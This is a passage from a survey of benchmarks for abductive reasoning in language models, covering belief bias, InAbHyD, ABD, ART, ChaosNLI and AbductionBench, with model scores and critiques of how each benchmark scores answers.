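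Without examples, GPT-4 solved 47.0 per cent of the consistent abduction problems, 34.9 per cent of the inconsistent ones and 42.9 per cent of the neutral ones. All four models did worse on inconsistent than on consistent abduction problems, with and without examples. Abe and colleagues conclude that human-like belief bias appears in abduction as well as deduction.

The effect is consistent in direction but small in absolute terms. GPT-4's 12-point gap is the difference between 31 and 23 correct answers. Some of that gap could also come from sensible caution. A person who doubts that a sweet restaurant makes everything spicy has a reason to reject an explanation that relies on that rule and answer "neither is a good explanation". GPT-4 gave that answer nine times in the abduction task, always wrongly. If most of those cases involved unbelievable rules, they would account for most of the gap.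 For Llama-3-70B with examples, the gap was 18 points in deduction and less than 2 in abduction.

Newer models show much less belief bias in deduction. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, 76 valid and 84 invalid. They measured belief bias as accuracy on problems where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on problems where they conflict. The difference was below 2 points for the four best models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got 99.6 per cent of the syllogisms right, and 31.6 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

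The large differences come partly from the dataset. Poddar and colleagues count nonsense conclusions about "blargs" and "zimons" as unbelievable, so most of the problems in the conflict group are valid and most in the agreement group are invalid. Going by their totals, a program that rejected every syllogism would get 78 per cent of the agreement group right and 26 per cent of the conflict group, so it would show a belief bias of 52 points even though it ignored believability. Llama 3.3 70B accepted fewer than half of the valid syllogisms. This problem doesn't affect the best models' near-zero differences, because those models made hardly any mistakes in either group.

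In one of their invalid syllogisms, all things with an engine need oil and cars need oil, so cars have engines. Rejecting this deduction is correct, but if the question were why cars need oil, "cars have engines" would be the correct answer in the Keio abduction task.

### Newer tests, and models that can write out their reasoning

The Keio experiment doesn't measure how well a model does when it can write out its reasoning. The two checks that solve a problem take only a few lines, and a model that wrote them might notice that neither option produces the observation. A model might also do worse if it used the extra text for a careful deduction.

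The ten-token limit does not by itself make conditional reasoning impossible. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, on the four inferences from a single rule, including affirming the consequent. The models had to answer 1 for valid or 2 for invalid, with no written reasoning. They averaged 97 to 99 per cent, even on sentences made of nonsense words. Small models of 2026 can therefore tell "if P then Q" from "if Q then P" and reject affirming the consequent in a single character. It is unknown whether they can also accept the same pattern when the task is to find an explanation.

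Longer reasoning does help with related problems. In the Wason selection task, the solver sees four cards and a rule such as "if a card has an odd number on one side, the other side has an uppercase letter", and must choose the cards that could break the rule. The right choices are the odd number and the lowercase letter, but people often pick the uppercase letter. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Abe, Ozeki and colleagues from the same Keio group gave ordinary models ten tokens and reasoning models at least 6,000. On arbitrary rules like this one, the reasoning models got 40 to 70 per cent right and the ordinary models 13 to 53 per cent. On rules about obligations, such as "a nurse must wear gloves if there is blood", three of the four reasoning models got at least 97 per cent.

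The groups contain different models, so the token limit isn't the only difference between them. When the five ordinary models wrote a chain of thought, three improved on the obligation rules and two got worse.

*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it tests the same Qwen models with and without reasoning, though only on deduction. The test uses the 24 syllogistic forms that traditional logic accepts. Modern logic rejects nine of them because they assume that the things in question exist, so a model that accepted all 24 would score 62.5 per cent by the modern standard. On English problems about existing things, Qwen3-8B rose from 69.6 to 97.7 per cent with reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 100.

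*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026), another study from the Keio group, gives a reason to expect models to struggle when the question changes. The reasoning models it tested were almost perfect on modus ponens and modus tollens, where formal logic and everyday judgment agree. Where the two disagree, the models mostly followed formal logic. For example, they accepted that "2 + 2 is not 5" implies "if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside". When asked to judge as people naturally would, they changed their answers only partly.

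If this preference carried over to the Keio abduction problems, a reasoning model could deduce correctly, answer the wrong question and score close to zero. A clear prompt might prevent that, since the reasoning models in the study did respond to instructions. Ozeki and colleagues excluded non-deductive inference, so their results don't show whether the preference carries over. Their models also rarely answered "undetermined", but their answer key contains only "yes" and "no", so this isn't evidence of the Keio collapse on "neither".

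*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tests abduction with written reasoning, on seven reasoning models and 120 people. The problems are short everyday stories in which one of two explanations is always right, so they contain no explicit rule to misread and no "neither" option. A direct answer would require running the 216 Keio problems in both tasks on a current reasoning model, with and without room to write out its reasoning.

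## Tests that reward the simplest explanation: InAbHyD and ABD

Each Keio problem has at most one right explanation, and ProofWriter's reference lists contain every right answer. In most abductive problems, too many hypotheses would explain the observation for anyone to list them all. A program can still score a free-form answer by checking whether its hypotheses explain the observations and then measuring how simple they are. The second step follows Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler of two otherwise equally good theories is better.

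*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) uses this method in a benchmark called InAbHyD (Inductive and Abductive Hypothesis Discovery). *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) applies it to rules that have exceptions. The two benchmarks measure simplicity differently, and ABD also checks whether an answer still works on new cases.

### How InAbHyD builds a problem

A program generates a small fictional world as a tree of concepts. Each concept can have properties ("dalpists are liquid"), members ("Jerry is a dalpist") and subtypes ("gergits are dalpists"). A subtype inherits the properties of the concepts above it. The concept names are nonsense words, so models can't rely on what they know about real animals. The tree's height, from one level to four, sets the difficulty.

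The program then deletes some statements and adds observations that the deleted statements would explain, about three for each. The model receives the incomplete world and the observations and must write hypotheses that explain all of them. The kind of inference depends on the kind of statement deleted:

| Deleted statement | Example | Kind of inference |
|---|---|---|
| a membership | Jerry is a dalpist | abduction |
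| a property | dalpists are rainy | induction, from several rainy dalpists |
| a subtype | dalpists are rompuses | both, according to Sun and Saparov |

Some problems have one deleted statement and others have several. Problems with several average 9 statements, 10 observations and 3 deleted statements at height 1. At height 4, they average about 47 statements, 20 observations and between 6 and 7 deleted statements.

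One of the purely abductive problems, of height 2, includes these statements:

- Gergits, rompuses and sarpers are dalpists.
- Dalpists are brown. Dalpists are liquid.
- Gergits are rainy.

The observations are that Pamela is rainy, liquid and brown. The deleted statement, "Pamela is a gergit", explains all three, since gergits are rainy and are also dalpists, which are brown and liquid. But "Pamela is a dalpist" together with "Pamela is rainy" explains them too. Both explanations are minimal, so minimality doesn't rule out either one.

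### Scoring an answer by how much each hypothesis explains

Sun and Saparov use three scores. *Strong accuracy* is exact match with the deleted statements. *Weak accuracy* only requires that the hypotheses explain every observation. The third score, *quality*, compares how much work the hypotheses do. Let H be the model's hypotheses, H\* the deleted statements, and n(h) the number of times that hypothesis h serves as a premise in the proofs of the observations. Then

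q(H) = (Σ n(h) / |H|) / (Σ n(h\*) / |H\*|)

if H explains all the observations, and q(H) = 0 otherwise. The top half is the average number of uses per hypothesis in the model's answer, and the bottom half is the same average for the deleted statements. In Pamela's case, the bottom half is 3, because "Pamela is a gergit" is a premise in all three proofs:

| Answer | Uses of each hypothesis | Average uses | Quality |
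|---|---|---|---|
| Pamela is a gergit | 3 | 3 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Pamela is a dalpist; Pamela is rainy | 2 and 1 | 1.5 | 1.5/3 = 0.5 |
| Pamela is rainy; Pamela is liquid; Pamela is brown | 1, 1 and 1 | 1 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| Pamela is a dalpist | leaves "rainy" unexplained | – | 0 |

The third answer just repeats the observations. Tafjord and colleagues excluded such answers from ProofWriter, but Sun and Saparov count an observation as a valid, if poor, explanation of itself. A program that copied the observations would get 100 per cent on weak accuracy and a quality of about a third, so a model's weak accuracy means little unless its quality is well above a third.

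The quality formula also has a loophole, because it averages the uses per hypothesis and doesn't count the hypotheses. Suppose a model answers "Pamela is a wumpus" and "wumpuses are gergits". Each of the three proofs needs both hypotheses, so each hypothesis has three uses, the average is 3 and the quality is 1. The model has invented an unnecessary kind of creature, which violates Occam's razor, yet its answer scores as well as "Pamela is a gergit" unless the checking program rejects unfamiliar names. Strong accuracy would reject the answer, but using it means going back to exact match.

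### What models scored on InAbHyD

Sun and Saparov tested seven models: GPT-5.4, o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3, and a version of Llama 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They used 100 problems for each setting and report most results as charts.

With one deleted statement and a tree of height 1, every model scored above 80 per cent on both weak and strong accuracy, but scores fell as the trees grew. The abductive problems were the easiest of the three kinds. At height 4, Gemma 3 27B reached a weak accuracy of nearly 50 per cent on them, compared with about 10 per cent when the deleted statement was a subtype. Sun and Saparov suggest that a model can often explain a membership observation by finding any concept with the right property, without understanding the tree's structure.

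With several deleted statements, the accuracy of every model except GPT-4o dropped from above 80 per cent at height 1 to below 50 per cent at height 2. The average number of deleted statements rose only from 3.0 to 3.5 between these heights, so the number of hypotheses alone can't explain the drop. At height 4, all the models had weak accuracy of at least 20 per cent, but their strong accuracy and quality were extremely low.

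To study the errors, Sun and Saparov read 200 responses and then had GPT-4o sort the rest into four types:

- **Unnecessary hypotheses.** A model writes "every gomper is rainy" and adds "every dropant is rainy", although dropants are gompers. This was the most common error at every height.
- **Wrong direction.** A model writes "rompuses are dalpists" when the observations call for "dalpists are rompuses". GPT-4 seemed to make a similar mistake in the Keio experiment, where it read rules as running both ways.
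- **Repeating an observation** as its own explanation.
- **Invented names.** A model uses a concept that isn't in the problem, usually one from a worked example.

The instructions may partly explain the first error. The prompts that Sun and Saparov print call for hypotheses "to explain all observations" but include no instruction to use as few as possible, so a model that adds a redundant but correct hypothesis has followed the prompt. The count of error types is also slightly uncertain, because the instructions given to GPT-4o number the categories differently from the paper. If the errors were counted by category number, the most common one would be repeating an observation.

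Worked examples helped when they resembled the test problem. Strong accuracy and quality improved at heights 3 and 4 when the prompt included eight solved problems of the same height, each with a step-by-step proof for every observation. Eight solved problems of height 1 with a single deleted statement made no significant difference. Models may have learned from the same-height examples to use the tree, or only that the expected answer is short.

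Sun and Saparov also studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is right. They compared two models trained this way, GPT-5.4 and o3, with Llama 3 70B. The two reasoning models did better on all three scores at every tree height. Their weak accuracy was often close to perfect on the smaller trees, but their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the trees grew. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because these models differ from Llama in many other ways. A reasoning template that told the model to work out the tree, propose hypotheses and then prove the observations from them generally gave better results than asking it to think step by step.

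Supervised training on InAbHyD data raised the strong accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B by 11 points at height 1 but by only 1.5 points at height 4. Sun and Saparov propose reinforcement learning on these data as a next step. If the reward were the quality score, a model could get full marks with needless intermediate concepts, the loophole described above.

They conclude that current models can't match "human-level parsimony", but their study has no human score to support this, because its participants chose among ready-made hypotheses instead of writing their own.

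### ABD: rules with exceptions

ABD uses rules that normally hold but have exceptions, such as "if it rained on a lawn, the lawn is wet, unless the lawn is exceptional". Each problem gives one such rule and several small worlds in which some objects break the rule unless they count as exceptional. The model must write a single formula that defines "exceptional" in every world.

Suppose rain fell on several lawns and one, under a large tree, stayed dry. Backward deduction proves that this lawn is exceptional, because otherwise the rule that rain wets lawns would make it wet. But it doesn't supply a general description of exceptional lawns. "The lawn is under a tree" is a hypothesis that fits, and so is "the lawn belongs to a corner house" if that is true of the dry lawn.

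ABD has a weaker requirement for a hypothesis than the usual definition of an explanation, which requires the hypothesis to entail the observation. Being under a tree doesn't entail that a lawn is dry, because the rule allows exceptional lawns to be wet or dry. The hypothesis only removes the contradiction between the rule and the dry lawn.

The benchmark replaces lawns and trees with abstract symbols. Objects can have properties P and Q and stand in relations R and S to one another. Under one of the seven rules, an object that bears R to something with property P has property Q, unless it is exceptional. The formula may not mention what the rule predicts. In the lawn example, this would ban "rain fell on it and it is dry", which restates the problem and would fit any world.

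### Three ways to treat unknown facts

The benchmark has three versions, which differ in how they treat facts that nobody recorded. In *ABD-Full*, an unrecorded fact counts as false. In *ABD-Partial*, a formula is valid if the rule holds under *some* way of filling in the unknown facts. In *ABD-Skeptical*, the rule must hold under *every* way of filling them in. Four lawns are enough to tell these apart:

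| Lawn | Rain | Wet | Under a tree | Exceptional in Full | Exceptional in Partial | Exceptional in Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | not recorded | no | yes | no | yes, if dry |
| 4 | not recorded | no | no | no | no | yes, if it rained |

ABD-Full treats lawn 3 as dry, so it must be exceptional, and treats lawn 4 as having had no rain, so the rule doesn't apply to it. ABD-Partial lets us suppose that lawn 3 is wet and that lawn 4 had no rain, which leaves lawn 2 as the only necessary exception. In ABD-Skeptical, the formula must also cover the unlucky case in which lawn 3 is dry and rain fell on lawn 4. (In the real problems, only facts about the relations R and S can be unknown.)

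The cost of a formula is the number of objects that it marks as exceptional. ABD-Partial counts them in the most favorable case and ABD-Skeptical in the least favorable. For the four lawns, two possible formulas compare as follows:

| Formula for "exceptional" | Full | Partial | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| "it is under a tree" | invalid | valid, cost 1 | invalid |
| "rain fell on it" | valid, cost 3 | valid, cost 3 | valid, cost 4 |
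| Fewest exceptions possible | 2 | 1 | 3 |

"Rain fell on it" is the rule's own condition. If every lawn that gets rain is exceptional, the rule predicts nothing, so no lawn can break it. The same trick works for all seven of ABD's rules, because the formula can always use the symbols in the rule's condition. A program that copied the condition would score 100 per cent on validity, in any world and under all three treatments. Batzoglou notes that validity is trivial to achieve by marking many or all objects as exceptional, which is why the cost matters.

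### How a solver checks a formula

The worlds contain only 9 to 12 objects, so a program can expand a statement about all objects into one condition per object. The lawn rule, for instance, becomes four conditions. Batzoglou represents each unknown fact as a true-or-false variable and passes the conditions to Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy them all.

ABD-Full has no unknown facts, so checking a formula only requires evaluating it. In ABD-Partial, Z3 looks for values of the unknown facts that satisfy every condition, and the formula is valid if it finds some. In ABD-Skeptical, Z3 looks for values that break at least one condition, and the formula is valid if there are none. The method needs no reference answer or judge, and a correct formula gets full credit even if nobody anticipated it.

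Z3 also computes the smallest number of exceptions that would make the rule hold in each world, and it can choose these objects one by one without describing them by a formula. A formula's *gap*, which Batzoglou reports per world, is the number of exceptions it makes beyond this minimum. The gap tends to overstate how many unnecessary exceptions a model's formula makes, because no single formula may reach the minimum in every world.

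To make the problems hard, the generator starts from a hidden formula, which Batzoglou calls a planted reference, and creates worlds in which that formula is valid and nearly optimal. It then tries up to 30 rival formulas, including common shortcuts from earlier models' answers. While any rival still scores well, the generator adds a world that defeats it, and it discards the problem if it can't add enough worlds to defeat them all. Other formulas can also be correct, and models sometimes find one that scores better than the planted formula.

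### Fewer exceptions, longer formulas

The 600 problems comprise 195 for ABD-Full, 243 for ABD-Partial and 162 for ABD-Skeptical, with six to nine worlds each on average. Between January and March 2026, Batzoglou tested eleven models on them. Unlike the models in the Keio experiment, those with a reasoning mode had an ample budget of 64,000 tokens. The prompt instructed models to give a valid formula first, then to minimize exceptions, and then to keep the formula short.

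The table lists the nine models that found valid formulas for more than half of the problems, ordered by the average size of their valid formulas. Size counts every symbol, so "x bears R to something that has P" has size 8. The last column shows how often a valid formula stayed valid on five new worlds that the model had not seen:

| Model | Valid formulas | Gap per world | Formula size | Still valid on new worlds |
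|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 1.55 | 10.8 | 83.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 1.51 | 11.0 | 86.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.5% | 1.84 | 11.1 | 89.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 1.30 | 12.3 | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 1.05 | 14.7 | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.9% | 1.23 | 16.6 | 62.5% |
| Grok 4 | 89.4% | 1.21 | 17.1 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 1.25 | 22.0 | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 0.42 | 65.9 | 28.5% |

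Of the other two models, GPT-4o found valid formulas for 20 per cent of the problems and Hermes 4 for 2 per cent. Copying out the rule's condition would have given a valid formula far more often.

Among the models that almost always found a valid formula, Claude Opus 4.6 marked the fewest unnecessary exceptions, but still about one per world. GPT-5.4 came much closer to the minimum number of exceptions, but its formulas were several times longer and most of them failed on new worlds. A long formula can make the rule hold by describing each exception separately, as in "it is under a tree, or it is next to a garage and opposite a school". An ABD-Full problem has only about eleven necessary exceptions across its nine worlds, so a model can cover them case by case without finding anything they have in common.

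All of GPT-5.4's valid ABD-Full formulas below size 15 still worked on the new worlds, compared with 15 per cent of those of size 30 or more. The model followed the prompt's order of priorities, which put fewer exceptions ahead of a shorter formula, but the prompt also warned that the formula would be tested on new worlds.

### What went wrong on held-out worlds

The generator draws each problem's five held-out worlds in the same way as the others but doesn't add any to rule out rival formulas. In each cell of the next table, the first figure is the share of problems with a valid formula on the original worlds and then on the held-out worlds. The second is the change in the gap for formulas valid on both.

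| Model | Full | Partial | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 → 87%, +1.34 | 98 → 51%, +0.92 | 99 → 49%, +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 99 → 87%, +1.35 | 97 → 68%, +1.00 | 98 → 52%, +0.21 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96 → 85%, +1.42 | 96 → 85%, +1.11 | 96 → 70%, +0.09 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96 → 88%, +1.27 | 95 → 85%, +1.14 | 96 → 69%, −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76 → 18%, +0.68 | 86 → 25%, +0.96 | 94 → 33%, +0.04 |

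Batzoglou finds that in ABD-Full and ABD-Partial, formulas mainly become wasteful, marking about one more unnecessary exception per world than before. In ABD-Skeptical, many formulas become invalid, but those that remain valid mark about as many exceptions as before. He suggests that having to allow for the worst case discourages models from minimizing exceptions in ways too specific to the original worlds, but makes validity harder to preserve.

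This contrast is clear for cost but less clear for validity. The new worlds do not explain the models' larger gaps, because the planted formula's gap barely changes, from 0.51 to 0.55 per world in ABD-Full and from 0.48 to 0.43 in ABD-Partial. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 47 points of validity in ABD-Partial and 50 in ABD-Skeptical, and GPT-5.4 lost about 60 under every treatment. Validity fell much more in ABD-Skeptical than under the other two treatments only for models with short formulas, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 4.1 Fast.

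### Is the simplest explanation the most plausible?

Sun and Saparov regard simpler hypotheses as more probable. Their example is birdsong outside the window, which probably comes from a bird and not from someone playing a recording. But each explanation is a single hypothesis for a single observation, so their quality score would rate the two equally. The bird is the better explanation because birds are more common than people who play birdsong outside windows. One could call the recording less simple because it involves a person, a speaker and a sound file, but then simplicity depends on how finely we divide a hypothesis into parts.

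Pamela's case raises a more serious objection. "Pamela is a gergit" entails both "Pamela is a dalpist" and "Pamela is rainy". A statement can't be more probable than anything it entails, so the answer with a quality of 1 can't be more probable than the answer with a quality of 0.5. Repeating the observations is the safest answer, since they are known to be true, but it scores only a third.

One reply is that the safest answer explains the least. Lipton distinguishes the likeliest explanation from the loveliest, and a single hypothesis that covers three observations is lovelier than an explanation that leaves Pamela's raininess unexplained. This reply defends the quality score as a measure of explanatory power, but gives up the claim that the score tracks probability.

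Sun and Saparov defend that claim with an argument from Bayesian probability. They assign probabilities to whole theories, each consisting of the observations and their proofs, so "Pamela is a gergit" is compared with "Pamela is some other dalpist that happens to be rainy". These two accounts exclude each other, so neither entails the other. Sun and Saparov assume that a theory whose proofs use fewer axioms always has a higher prior probability. Because explanations that entail an observation are ranked by their priors alone, the theory that adds the fewest new axioms is the most probable.

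The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption, which the paper calls mild. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that only dalpists are both brown and liquid, and that 10 of every 100 dalpists are gergits. If a fifth of the other 90 are also rainy, there are 18 rainy dalpists that aren't gergits, so the probability that Pamela is a gergit is 10/28, or about 0.36, and the simple explanation is probably false. If only 2 per cent of the other dalpists are rainy, the probability is 10/11.8, or about 0.85. Simplicity is a good guide in the second case because the alternative requires an unlikely coincidence. An InAbHyD problem contains no such frequencies, so a reasoner can't tell which case applies. The simplest answer is correct because the generator chose the observations to fit it.

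Sun and Saparov also compared their score with human judgment. Three annotators with graduate-level science degrees picked the best of three hypotheses for each of 100 problems. The score agreed with the majority 79 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice and 51 per cent for a rule based on length. But the annotators were told that the hypothesis should be "as concise as possible", so the agreement shows that the score captures what people mean by a concise explanation, but not whether they find concise explanations more believable.

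ABD tests formulas on held-out worlds, where each formula either works or fails, so the test doesn't presuppose the answer. On problems where several models found valid formulas, those no longer than the planted formula stayed valid on new worlds 85 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for longer ones. This supports a preference for short hypotheses. However, different kinds of simplicity can conflict, as the model that needed the fewest exceptions wrote the longest formulas and did worst on new worlds.

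Two features of the benchmark weaken this evidence. Short formulas may stay valid on new worlds partly because they mark too many objects as exceptions, as "rain fell on it" does. Consistent with this, the short formulas that stayed valid gained 0.95 unnecessary exceptions per new world, while the long ones gained only 0.52. The generator also keeps a new world only if the planted formula is valid there, so a fairly compact formula always works. Real lawns might have no such formula, because their exceptions could have a dozen unrelated causes.

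## ART and AbductionBench: explanations of everyday and expert cases

In InAbHyD and ABD, a program can check any answer because the problem states every rule of its invented world. Everyday explanations depend on background knowledge that nobody has written down, so tests of them usually judge answers by the opinion of crowdworkers or against an explanation that someone wrote in advance.

### A story with its middle missing

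Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, introduced ART, the best-known test of this kind. Each problem gives the beginning and the ending of a short story. In one, Carl goes to a store in desperate need of flour tortillas for a recipe, and then he leaves the store very frustrated. The model works on one of two tasks:

- **αNLI** (abductive natural language inference): choose the more plausible of two explanations, here that the cashier was rude or that the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones.
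- **αNLG** (abductive natural language generation): write an explanation.

Both explanations of Carl's mood could be true, and neither follows from the story, so the task is abduction and not backward deduction. It also drops the requirement that a hypothesis entail the observation, since Carl might have shrugged off the missing tortillas. Bhagavatula and colleagues define the right answer as the hypothesis h that is most probable given the beginning O₁ and the ending O₂:

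P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁).

The beginning is background, like the theory T in a logical problem, and the ending is the observation to explain. In the logical version, every explanation gives the observation a probability of 1, so only the priors matter. In ART, explanations can also differ in how probable they make the ending. If we knew nothing about Carl, a rude cashier would be a better guess than a gap in the tortilla selection. The gap is the better explanation only because we know from the beginning what he wanted.

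### How the stories became a test

Bhagavatula and colleagues took the beginnings and endings from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories. Five crowdworkers per story each explained what happened in between, in fewer than ten words. Other workers then changed a few words in these explanations to make them implausible. The 17,801 training stories average about four different plausible explanations and nine implausible ones each.

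Crowdworkers often leave clues in wrong answers, such as a telltale choice of words, that let a model pick the right one without understanding the story. To remove such clues, Bhagavatula and colleagues used a procedure called adversarial filtering, with Google's language model BERT as the opponent:

1. Train BERT on a random part of the stories.
2. Find the remaining stories in which BERT prefers the right explanation.
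3. For many of these, swap in another pair from the same story that BERT finds harder to tell apart.
4. Repeat, for 50 rounds in total.

The filter cut BERT's accuracy from over 88 per cent to about 69 per cent, where guessing gives 50. A majority vote of crowdworkers was right 91.4 per cent of the time. But the filter had selected pairs that BERT in particular found hard, so it created part of this gap. When the researchers filtered against OpenAI's first GPT model instead, BERT scored 72 per cent and GPT fell below 53. Some clues in the explanations also survived the filter, as BERT got 59.5 per cent right when it saw only the two explanations and no story.

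The filter can also keep mislabelled problems. If an explanation that a worker wrote as implausible is really the better one, a good model will choose it and be marked wrong, and the filter will keep the pair because it looks like a hard problem. In a sample of 1,000 test problems, crowdworkers found that 22 per cent of the wrong explanations made a coherent story but were less plausible than the right ones.

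For the writing task, Bhagavatula and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each explanation accounted for the story. The crowdworkers accepted 96 per cent of the explanations written by people and at most 45 per cent of those from versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

### A hundred opinions on each story

The label in ART records which explanation a worker wrote as plausible. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) tested how well such labels represent people's judgments. For their dataset ChaosNLI, they collected 100 new votes on each of the 1,532 problems in ART's development set. They screened voters with easy problems on which people almost always agree, and blocked voters who kept getting them wrong.

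The majority disagreed with the original label in 163 of the problems (10.64 per cent). In one, Sadie is on a huge hike and luckily pushes herself to reach the peak. The original answer is that she wanted to go to the top, but 58 of the 100 voters chose the explanation that she almost gave up halfway. In another, Uncle Jock can't believe he is rich, lives well for a year and is then poor again. The original answer is that he spent his money on extravagant things, but 52 voters preferred the nearly identical explanation that he managed his finances poorly.

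People's votes on most problems were either nearly unanimous or close to evenly split. The language models of 2020 were right about 90 per cent of the time on the problems where people agreed most, but hardly better than chance where they agreed least. Most of the errors the models shared were on problems that also divided people.

This limits what a score on ART can mean. A model that always chose the majority's answer would match the original labels on 89.4 per cent of the development set. To score higher, a model must match some labels that most people rejected, perhaps because it picks up leftover clues or because the answers were in its training data. Nie and colleagues also had a separate group of 100 people vote on 200 of the problems. Its majority matched the original labels 88.5 per cent of the time and the first group's majority 97 per cent of the time, so people's collective judgment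 is stable.

A single label also treats a 52–48 vote like a unanimous one. This loses information about abduction, because two reasonable people can rank explanations differently if they start from different priors. Nie and colleagues propose measuring the distance between a model's probabilities and the distribution of votes, where 0 means identical. The best model of 2020 scored 0.21, compared with 0.32 for assigning equal probabilities and 0.04 for a second group of people. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) found that larger models trained to follow instructions also failed to match people's disagreements in ChaosNLI.

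### AbductionBench: 27 datasets in one format

ART is now part of AbductionBench, the 27-dataset collection that Salimi and colleagues published in November 2026. They sorted the datasets along three dimensions. One is whether the model selects or generates a hypothesis. Another is the field, with ten categories that include medicine, everyday events, mysteries, scientific discovery, computer faults and cybersecurity. The last is how the evidence arrives:

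- **At once** (21 datasets): the model sees all the evidence from the start.
- **In instalments** (one dataset): the evidence arrives in a fixed order, and the model names a hypothesis after each part.
- **On request** (five datasets): the model asks questions or runs tests, and its choices determine what it learns.

The eight models come from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. On the datasets that supply all the evidence at once, Salimi and colleagues tested them as they did on ProofWriter, with 50 problems per dataset and six answers to each problem, three with a chain of thought and three without. On the other six datasets, each model worked through each of the 50 problems only once. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, and an LLM judge scored most of the written ones.

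The collection uses "abduction" broadly. In the climate dataset, the model judges how far evidence supports a claim and doesn't have to explain anything. Some of the mysteries come close to deduction. In one, a customer named Louis returns to his dressing room at 10:36 and a salesman finds him stabbed at 11:10. The salesman remembers where every other customer was, and only Justin Tanner was in the fitting rooms between those times. If the salesman's account is complete, a reader can eliminate the other suspects by backward deduction. ART's stories don't allow this kind of elimination because nobody could list everything that might have frustrated Carl.

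### Choosing an explanation and writing one

Choosing between ART's two explanations has become easy for the larger models. These are the shares of correct choices, in per cent:

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 94.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 71.3 | 87.3 |
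| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 65.3 | 74.7 |

The four larger models do about as well as the groups of people did in 2019. Jev, a commercial system that outputs a choice with probabilities and writes no text, scored 86.7 per cent. On mysteries with many clues, Jev scored 36.0 per cent and the best language model scored 73.3. Choosing between two short explanations evidently takes little reasoning compared with weighing a long case.

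When the models had to write the explanation themselves, the average score on ART fell from 84.5 to 38.2 per cent. On e-CARE, another dataset about everyday causes, it fell from 82.8 to 47.5. Salimi and colleagues conclude that proposing an explanation is harder than recognizing one. That is probably true, but these numbers are weak evidence for it because the two tasks use different scoring rules.

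### How an LLM judge scores free text

AbductionBench uses an LLM judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which receives the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer. The judge is instructed to give 1 if the candidate identifies the same underlying cause as the reference, even if the wording or level of detail differs. An answer that names a different cause, or avoids committing to one, gets 0.

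The judge compares two explanations and is not instructed to check whether the candidate explains the observations. In one ART story, the narrator's wife has Martin Luther King Day off, and the couple then spends a relaxing evening on the couch. The right option in the multiple-choice version is that they spent the day bicycling at a lake. This is easy to recognize next to the alternative, that they had no time to do anything, but a model has almost no chance of coming up with the lake without seeing the options. If it writes that the couple spent the day cleaning out the garage, that explains the evening equally well, but the instructions call for a 0 because the cause is different.

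Five workers wrote explanations for each ART story and produced about four different ones, so one worker's explanation would probably often fail this test when judged against another's. Nobody has reported how often the judge would accept one worker's explanation with another's as the reference. Without that figure, we can't tell how far 38 per cent is from the best possible score.

The survey *Wiring the 'Why'*, by an overlapping group, scored the same writing task differently. Salimi and colleagues counted 94 per cent of GPT-5.4's explanations for ART stories as valid. Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared them with the human-written references and preferred GPT-5.4's 71.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 chose the right explanation in 87.2 per cent of the multiple-choice problems, so by this measure it was better at writing explanations than at choosing them. Qwen2.5 3B, the weakest model in the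 survey, wrote valid explanations 64.6 per cent of the time. The two studies tested different models, but the scoring rule is the most likely reason for most of the difference between 94 and 38 per cent.

Average scores on other writing tasks in AbductionBench point the same way:

| Dataset | What the model writes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4BioHypoGen | a biomedical hypothesis | 62.2% |
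| UNcommonsense | an explanation of an unusual everyday situation | 60.7% |
| Matter to Mechanism | a mechanism in materials science | 50.0% |
| ART | the middle of a short story | 38.2% |
| MedCaseReasoning | a diagnosis | 37.8% |

Models probably score higher on biomedical hypotheses than on everyday stories because the background of a research paper narrows down which hypothesis the study tested, while the beginning and ending of a story leave many possible middles. The scores then partly measure how predictable the reference answer is, and probably don't show that models find biomedical hypotheses easier.

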